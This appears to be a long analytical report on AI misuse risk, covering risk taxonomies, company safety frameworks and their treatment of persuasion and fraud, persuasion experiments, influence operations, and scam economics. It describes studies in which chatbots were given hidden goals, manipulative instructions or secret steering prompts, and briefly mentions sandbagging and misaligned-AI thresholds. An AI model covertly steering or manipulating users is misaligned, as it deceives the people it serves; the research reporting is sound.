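In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about the 24 risk subdomains in the MIT repository, and reported the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons, and may revise their answers. If organisations took no further measures against AI risks, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. Even with practical countermeasures,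 it gave all 24, including fraud, a chance of more than 5%.

These figures are hard to use as probabilities. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

The panel was not committed to that figure, because the categories overlap and the risks are not independent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". They describe their numbers as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. The severity scale, as the paper's text describes it, also has a gap between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which begin above $100 billion. The FBI's 2025 total of $20.88 billion would fit neither. The ranking of risks is more useful than the percentages because a regulator can see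 from it which risks the panel considers worse.

### Uneven tests and failures of imagination

A misuse can appear on a list without anyone testing for it. Rauh and colleagues collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023. Of these, 95 concerned unfair representation and toxic language, and 23% of those 95 measured the association between gender and occupation. Malicious use was among the areas with notably thin coverage. They found four evaluations of audio and none of video, although voice and video made up 49 of the 56 links for impersonation in the press sample of Marchal and colleagues. Developers have written many tests since then, so these counts are out of date, but the reasons for the imbalance may last longer. Researchers reuse existing tests, and examining a model's output is easier than studying what people do with it.

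Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, studied an earlier stage, when someone has to think of the harm. A major AI conference, NeurIPS, had begun asking researchers to describe how others might misuse their work and what would follow if it failed. Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of the papers. Some researchers assumed that only users could have bad intentions, or considered harm only in connection with war, government or mass disaster. Others argued that theoretical work was exempt. One team stated that its method would have no negative ethical or social consequences. The study gives examples but no counts, so it doesn't show how common these attitudes were.

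Boyarskaya and colleagues think that using a checklist can make a risk assessment worse, because checklists tend to be general and can narrow people's idea of what counts as harm. They give the example of programs built to judge whether product reviews are favourable, which others later used to predict suicidal intent. Someone assessing such a program against a list of risks for online shops would have had little reason to think of psychiatric patients.

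### What an incomplete list is good for

Defenders of taxonomies can accept all of this and still argue that one is needed. NIST's risk framework notes that organisations have limited resources and must set priorities, and it is hard to set priorities without naming the options. A list also makes some omissions visible. Rauh and colleagues noticed that audio tests were missing because they had charted their six areas of harm against the different media and found empty cells.

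A shared list also makes assessments easier to compare. Two developers who each say they tested for "abuse" may have tested for different things, but if both use the 314 types in AIR 2024, a reader can compare their assessments type by type. Slattery and colleagues likewise argue that a shared reference helps people coordinate research, audits and regulation.

Comparability is reason enough to keep making lists, but developers who all test against the same 314 types will all miss any type that isn't listed, and their agreement may look like independent confirmation that nothing is wrong. Incident reports and monitoring of real use can supply missing entries, though usually only after someone has tried the misuse.

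## Which misuses are tested before release, and which are left to usage rules

AI companies test for far fewer misuses than the taxonomies list. Before releasing a model, the largest developers test it for a few dangers they consider severe and rely on usage policies for the rest. They publish these choices in documents usually called safety frameworks. OpenAI added persuasion to its tested dangers in 2023 and removed it in 2025. Its framework has never had separate categories for fraud or mass-produced text.

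### From a danger to a threshold

Most frameworks follow roughly the same procedure. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) it goes like this:

1. The company chooses a few "tracked categories". The April 2025 version has three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.
2. For each category it writes a threat model and sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new one. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021.
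3. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what a determined attacker could get out of it. Automated tests come first, and experts investigate further if the results are unclear.
4. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides.

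Even for tracked dangers, OpenAI treats a test result as a lower limit on what a model can do, not an upper one, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

Crossing a threshold can delay a company's work and take up computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. The company applied its strictest security rules to work involving Astra and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they complied. It also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that such monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first of its kind. No score on a persuasion test could trigger this process,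 because OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion.

### Persuasion at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It rated models by the level of human persuasion they could match at almost no cost.

| Level | The model's content persuades as well as | Could OpenAI release the model? |
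|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Yes |
| Medium | Typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Yes |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Only if safeguards reduced the risk to medium |
| Critical | Something that could make almost anyone act against their own interest | No, and it could not develop the model further until safeguards reduced the risk to high |

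OpenAI placed scams at the medium level of its persuasion category. It wrote that a model at this level would significantly help typical scammers and spear phishers, who tailor their messages to one target, and compared the effect to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. A model rated medium could still be released. OpenAI rated mass-produced articles of poor quality low, on the grounds that plenty already exist and they have little effect. So even while OpenAI tracked persuasion, the category could only stop the release of models with much greater powers than ordinary fraud or mass-produced text requires.

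In April 2025 the company rewrote the framework and dropped persuasion. It now tracks a danger only if the danger meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or could exist, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
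- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can repair it.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these five criteria, citing its definition of severe harm but not addressing each criterion. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where a picture or text came from. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

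Persuasion seems to fail some of the criteria mainly because of how OpenAI words them. A foreign government may swing a national election without killing anyone or destroying property, so the harm can't be counted in deaths or dollars. A campaign in which each voter gets a separate conversation, at a price a small group can afford, might well count as net new, even though propaganda is old. Whether the harm can be repaired is also debatable. A false belief can be corrected in principle, but only if the person who holds it wants the correction, and an election result usually stands for years.

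In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the downgrade of persuasion for *Fortune*. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-made fakes, called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to it.

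One safety researcher from outside OpenAI anonymously defended the decision to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He thought it was reasonable because malicious persuasion is hard to test for before release and much vaguer than helping with a chemical attack.

His point about testing is the best argument for removing the threshold, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped listing persuasion altogether. The new framework created "research categories" for dangers that don't meet the five criteria but deserve more study, partly because some of them can't yet be measured rigorously. Persuasion would have fitted there, alongside nuclear weapons and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Radsch's objection is harder to answer within any framework of this type, because harm to a vulnerable minority can be grave for each person and still fall far short of thousands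 of deaths.

### What happened to the "unknown unknowns"

The two versions also differ in how they treat unforeseen dangers. In 2023, OpenAI made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the framework's five main elements and admitted that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". The Preparedness team had to use research and observed misuse to watch for new kinds of catastrophic risk, and argue for adding them to the list. It also had to send a monthly report covering this work to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board.

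OpenAI's 2025 framework has no process for finding unknown dangers and no longer uses the phrase "unknown unknowns". It starts instead from the belief that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm. OpenAI promises to review its tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and the whole framework at least once a year. Safeguards must address all "plausible known" routes to severe harm. The search for unknown dangers does not appear in any of the change log's twelve entries, though one covers giving less priority to safety drills.

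OpenAI believes that the number of severe dangers is limited, which assumes that hardly any unlisted misuse is severe. But its criteria make that assumption hard to disprove from the list, because a danger must have an identifiable causal path before OpenAI will track it, and an unknown danger by definition has none.

The practical loss may be modest. The 2023 text included no method for finding unknown dangers beyond reading research and watching users, and OpenAI still investigates misuse and consults outside experts. But it gave up a standing duty to look for such dangers, with a named team and a monthly deadline. Without that duty, a new danger is more likely to get attention only after it has caused trouble.

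### Harmful manipulation returns without a test

The subject returned in regulation as "harmful manipulation", which the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. The Code is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. (It uses "systemic" for large-scale risks from the most advanced models, including their misuse, while Bengio and colleagues use the word differently.) Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament complained in April 2025 that the latest draft of the Code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

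On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how the company meets the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The Preparedness Framework stays in force. The new framework covers the same four risks as the Code. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. That description doesn't mention scams.

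The document describes three tiers of ability, with examples, for each risk except harmful manipulation, which gets only a short paragraph calling OpenAI's approach exploratory. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release.

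OpenAI's practice has changed little since April 2025, although the company now justifies it differently. Under the Preparedness Framework, persuasion does not meet the framework's criteria, whereas the newer document treats manipulation as a systemic risk that the company does not yet know how to assess. The newer position leaves more room for a test later, because a better method would remove the obstacle.

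In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps it as an "exploratory" threshold. A model crosses the threshold if, through its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. A representative told Axios that the company had built a new set of tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later described a study in which researchers measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to an AI system or a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour.

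A competitor runs such tests, which weakens the argument that manipulation can't be tested before release, but this doesn't show that the results predict harm outside the laboratory. The threshold is also high. In 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a lower kind of threshold for harms that are significant but not severe. So far it has applied this to weapons of mass destruction and to misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend), but not to manipulation.

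Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy paired levels of ability with required safeguards and promised a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. The company leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and handles legal requirements in separate documents.

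| Rules | Names persuasion or manipulation as a risk? | Threshold for it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Yes | Yes, four levels |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Only to exclude it | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes | No; monitoring after release |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Companies describe their own approach |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Yes | One, exploratory |
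| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | No | No |

None of these company documents has a separate threshold for fraud or for mass-produced text. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework again, citing cyberattacks and the control of its own models, but it did not mention persuasion.

### Why fraud stays below the bar

Reported fraud losses are far below these thresholds. The FBI's total for reported losses from all internet crime in 2025 was $20.88 billion, about a tenth of what the Preparedness Framework counts as severe if "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. The FBI marked $893 million of this as AI-related. True losses from AI-related fraud would have to be more than 200 times that to reach the threshold.

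The Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower bar, but fraud still misses it because the losses are spread across many separate incidents. OpenAI includes among severe harms any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". Victims reported losing $8.65 billion to investment fraud in 2025, but it would take about 8,400 average losses to reach $1 billion. A campaign in which one gang defrauded that many investors might count as a single incident, but separate frauds by a thousand unconnected gangs using the same model would not, even if they stole more in total.

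Companies also consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of about 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. These baselines stay fixed from one release to the next. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though, it may also consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected. For fraud, there will nearly always be such models, since so many can write a convincing letter. Each company can then truthfully conclude that its own release adds little risk.

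A further difficulty is that no test of a model corresponds to the total. The yearly loss from a type of scam is roughly

loss = attempts × share that succeed × average loss per success

Suppose fraudsters send 10 million messages a year, one in 20,000 succeeds, and each success brings in $2,000. They make $1 million from 500 victims. A new model that is twice as persuasive might raise that to $2 million, and a persuasion test would probably detect the difference. Now suppose the new model is no more persuasive than the old one, but is so cheap and easy to use that fraudsters send 100 times as many messages. If the success rate holds, they make $100 million, yet both models get the same score on the persuasion test. The success rate would probably fall as filters and victims adapted, but it would have to fall by 98% to bring the total down to $2 million. A laboratory can't measure the number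 of attempts or the average loss by questioning a model, because the first depends on prices and on how many people turn to crime, and the second depends largely on banks.

Mass-produced text fits a capability threshold even less well. A threshold is useful for an ability that some models have and others lack, but every current model can write a passable product review or school essay. The harm comes from the number of reviews and essays, and much of it is wasted time and lost trust, which have no agreed monetary value. There is usually no single event that an investigator could call an incident.

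### Whether this is the right place for the line

Companies have good reasons to keep the list of tested dangers short. Experiments with human participants take time, and in 2025 OpenAI noted that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep up. Safeguards also cost money, as the monitoring of Astra shows. If testers have only a few weeks, they should arguably spend them on dangers that could be catastrophic the first time they occur. A company that misjudges how useful its chatbot is to scammers can ban accounts, change the model and try again, while banks tighten their checks. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about manipulation, saying that very costly protection against theft of the model isn't justified because the harm would come more slowly and society can defend itself.

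This argument is sound for a hosted model whose misuse comes to light quickly. It is much weaker for fraud that nobody notices, and learning from a fraud afterwards does not recover the victims' money. The argument fails for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI counts the release of a model's weights as a change that may require new tests, but those tests cover only the tracked categories. For persuasion and fraud, the company relies on monitoring users after release, which it can't do when people run the model themselves.

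Companies track dangers that they can measure, and they invest most in tests for those dangers. A danger that starts out hard to measure may stay that way because nobody has to measure it.

Another weakness of usage policies, which would be easier to fix, is that they don't require the company to act if violations become common. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a level of fraud at which it must delay a release or add a safeguard. Setting such a level would not require testing the model's abilities. Anthropic already labels its thresholds "capability or usage", and the one for misaligned AI depends partly on how heavily people rely on the systems. A company could likewise commit to stronger identity checks once confirmed fraud on its service passed a stated number of cases per million users. The count would miss undetected fraud, but it would put a limit on a misuse that the present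 thresholds leave out.

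## Persuasion: large effects in experiments, small ones in ordinary use

OpenAI no longer tests persuasion as a severe danger, but researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of people and found that a few minutes of open argument with a chatbot can change political opinions substantially. When a chatbot slipped the same kind of argument into eight weeks of ordinary use, opinions hardly changed. The chatbot found an opportunity to make the argument in only about 3.4% of conversations, and a passing remark persuaded people much less than a full argument did.

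### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people first rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as that the government should build more prisons. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to talk with a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group, which talks about something else or has no conversation. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again. If the persuasion group now averages 58 and the control group 50, the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points. The control group matters because answers drift between the two ratings even when nobody has argued for the statement.

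Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert the effect into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread:

effect = (average of persuaded group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

If the standard deviation is 25 points, a shift of 8 points is 0.32 standard deviations.

This figure counts every change of mind, including one produced by a good argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A shift of 8 points could come from good arguments or from manipulation, so a study of manipulation also has to examine what the chatbot wrote.

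### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

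Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |
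| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

The second row matters most for misuse. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model, which has open weights and 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Someone with little money could do the same, so safeguards on the largest commercial models don't limit how persuasive a chatbot can be.

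As the last row shows, none of the three personalisation methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than one point. This contradicts the common fear that a chatbot will win people over by tailoring its arguments to each of them.

The most persuasive chatbots filled their replies with checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims look more like a by-product of the persuasion than its cause. When one large model was told to make up information, it made more false claims but was not detectably more persuasive. If false claims are a by-product, a chatbot that kept to the truth might persuade nearly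 as well, and a test for false statements would miss it.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Better training could raise these figures, but the researchers doubted that people outside a paid survey would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot.

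### Manipulative wording and its results

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with the chatbot, and divided the sum again. They could then stake a small bonus on their decision. In the other tasks, they could sign a petition, donate part of their bonus, or give up some of it for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the funds, charities and supplements.

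One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, while another had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. The control group read cards that argued for one side, so the results show how much more persuasive the chatbot was than the cards.

The researchers used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the chatbot's replies, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. They did this only for public policy, where they had checked the method against human judgements. The version instructed to manipulate used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Both versions persuaded more people than the cards on most measures, but the researchers found no significant difference in how persuasive the two were.

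In finance, a chatbot instructed to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen an existing preference, but no more likely to reverse it or to stake money. In health, the manipulative version changed more minds than the cards, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. How often a chatbot used manipulative cues therefore did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

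People changed their minds less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other people or cast doubt on the listener's surroundings. These correlations are weak evidence, since the researchers tested many of them without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt because the listener is already resisting.

Developers can easily count manipulative sentences in transcripts without human participants, but this result means a low count doesn't establish that few people will be persuaded. Test results from one setting also don't carry over well to another. The chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

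### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

All of these experiments put people into a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured what happens when the conversation has to arise by itself. They built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they divided 3,160 people at random into three groups:

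- 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and, at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The secret instructions told the chatbot to bring up basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it touches on jobs, taxes and money, and few Americans have firm opinions about it. Although they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, only a third of the first group had seen basic income mentioned after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and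 exposure rose to 60% by the end.

The quiet campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If opinions follow a bell curve, the larger shift would move someone from the middle of the group past about one in seven of its members, and the smaller shift past about one in seventy.

Some of the gap exists because 40% of the first group never saw the message. The average for the whole group combines people who were exposed with people who were not:

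average effect = (share exposed × effect on them) + (share not exposed × effect on them)

If the secret instructions had no effect on people who never saw basic income mentioned, the second term is zero, and

effect per exposed person ≈ 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057

This is still about a sixth of 0.36. If each exposed person had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22.

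The division is valid only if the instructions had no effect on unexposed people. That assumption could fail if the instructions affected the chatbot's other answers about taxes or work. For instance, if they moved unexposed people by 0.01 standard deviations, the effect per exposed person would be 0.050. Velez and colleagues make the same assumption but get 0.068, because they divide by 51 percentage points, which is how much the instructions raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. They also assume that the instructions never prevented anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. Their figure is just under a fifth of 0.36.

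Exposed people also received much less argument, a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. More frequent brief mentions didn't seem to help. Participants whose earlier chats had the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas an exposed person might have read the chatbot's remark weeks before the final survey. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to between 0.13 and 0.15, a little over twice the effect per exposed person rather than six times. The comparison is rough because it mixes two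 studies, and Velez and colleagues cancelled the later survey that would have shown how long their own effects lasted. But it suggests that the tenfold difference makes quiet persuasion look weaker than it is among the people it reaches.

### What the field result bounds

The field experiment provides a measured upper limit, which is rare in this subject. The 95% confidence interval for the quiet campaign's effect runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, so an effect much above 0.07 would be hard to reconcile with the data. This limit applies to a company that changes its chatbot's instructions to steer its own users on one policy for eight weeks. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the quiet campaign changed support by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

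A shift of one percentage point could still decide a close vote. If 2 million voters in a state use the same chatbot, that shift would move 20,000 of them from no to yes and change the margin by 40,000. A company would also presumably push everyone in the same direction, whereas the experiment pushed opponents and supporters in opposite directions, moving opponents by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022.

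A company that tried harder would also be easier to catch. Participants in the first group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it, even though the instructions were restrained. Outsiders can also send a public chatbot the same questions every week and compare the answers.

Most of the misuses that worry people fall outside this limit. The chatbot in the experiment had to wait for a user to mention money or jobs, but someone running a fake account can raise any subject with anyone. Mass messaging can also do harm without persuading the public, for example by flooding a regulator with AI-written comments. Effects may also vary by topic. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have already taken sides, but people may have weaker opinions about an unfamiliar investment. The study also changed only the chatbot's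 instructions, and Hackenburg and colleagues had found larger gains from training.

The average effect is least informative about selected targets. If one person in a hundred moved by 3.4 standard deviations and nobody else moved, the average would be 0.034. That would be almost useless to a political campaign but valuable to a fraudster who could find the people who moved.

### What influence operations use the models for

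In January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry and colleagues published a forecast called *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, which would bring in new actors and help firms that sell it. Operators could write convincingly for cultures they knew poorly, and they could vary the wording of their posts to make a campaign harder to spot. The forecast also included chatbots that argue with targets one at a time, a format that later proved persuasive in experiments.

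The first cases did not spread far. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five influence operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The scale rates how far an operation's material travels, from 1 to 6. Low scores are for material that stays among the operation's own accounts. At 4 it has crossed into other media, at 5 prominent people have amplified it, and at 6 it has led to a policy change or other concrete action, or to a call for violence.

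Scores were higher in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake research institute that used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting its website. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked on the site, 34 were copied from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, covered one Russian operation and one Iranian one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the ratings.

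| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian fake institute, August 2026 | Posts promoting its website | Low 3 |
| Russian front in Latin America, October 2026 | Reports to the operators' superiors | 5 |
| Iranian fake journalists, October 2026 | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | 4 |
| The same Iranian operation | Batches of social media comments | 2 |

The operation in Latin America was the first that OpenAI had rated at 5. Its operators ran a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. In one case they claimed to have sent schools in Lima a letter from a fake education office, telling the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member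 of the European Parliament.

The 5 rates the whole operation, not just AI's contribution to it. Bot Mutiny reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to produce campaign material. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that local staff, who apparently did not know they worked for Russians, wrote most of the centre's original content. ChatGPT did make some of the fakes, including forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

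KPBS (2025) reported similar office work in an earlier influence operation, whose operators had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. Such documents help investigators, but operators also exaggerate in them. OpenAI warned that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The Iranian operation fits the 2023 forecast better. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped them write language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a hired commercial firm, which was also part of the forecast. The mass-produced comments, by contrast, attracted few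 likes, views or replies. Neither case, as reported, involved chatbots arguing with people one on one.

OpenAI concluded that both operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, and that they used AI to make some of the work easier. This suggests a modest marginal risk in these two cases, though nobody has estimated it. The Breakout Scale can't be used to estimate it, because it records where a story spread, not what readers believed afterwards. Nobody surveyed Peruvians before and after the Bandera story, so there is no figure to compare with 0.034 or 0.36.

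### Whether fears of AI propaganda are exaggerated

Sceptics accept that chatbots can persuade, but argue that people rarely give them the chance. Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, which Velez and colleagues cite, support this. Before the US midterm elections, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude mentioned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included requests for advice on how to vote. People who do raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most engaged, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade. The quiet campaign's effect was about the size of a political advertisement's effect on how much people like a candidate, which researchers also consider small.

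Influence operations also struggle to get attention. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told KQED in 2024 that AI can increase the volume of propaganda and improve its translation, but doesn't solve the main problem of distribution. In June 2026 OpenAI found no meaningful spread of a Chinese campaign against American data centres beyond the campaign's own accounts. The company has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

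This is a good argument against the prediction that easily produced text would by itself swing public opinion, but a weaker one for ruling out larger effects in the future. Attention is scarce today partly because people use chatbots mainly for other things, and Velez and colleagues expect opportunities for persuasion to grow as that changes. The Iranian operators also showed that good writing can help with distribution, since editors are more willing to publish articles that read well.

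The record of real operations is incomplete in a way that favours the sceptics. Goldstein, one of the 2023 forecasters, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into a single OpenAI report. Investigators find the operations that make mistakes, so a campaign that persuades people without drawing attention is the least likely to be among the 30. OpenAI's count also misses operations that use only open-weight models.

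## Fraud: how cheaper conversation changes which scams pay

Unlike a political campaign, which needs to move many people a little, a fraudster can make a living from one person in a thousand. The other 999 matter only because of the cost of writing to them, which language models have cut. The saving is largest in scams that need weeks of individual conversation, such as romance and investment fraud. It is much smaller at the end of a scam, when someone has to collect the money and hide where it came from. In experiments, chatbots have won people's trust and written emails that got people to click on links. Nobody has measured how much money people have lost because of AI, and the FBI's figure of $893 million is not a measure of those losses.

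### From finding a victim to laundering the money

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then talks them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims of such scams and 145 people who had worked in them in Southeast Asia, many of whom were survivors of human trafficking. Two OpenAI reports on banned accounts, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), describe what three scam networks, all very probably in Cambodia, asked ChatGPT to do.

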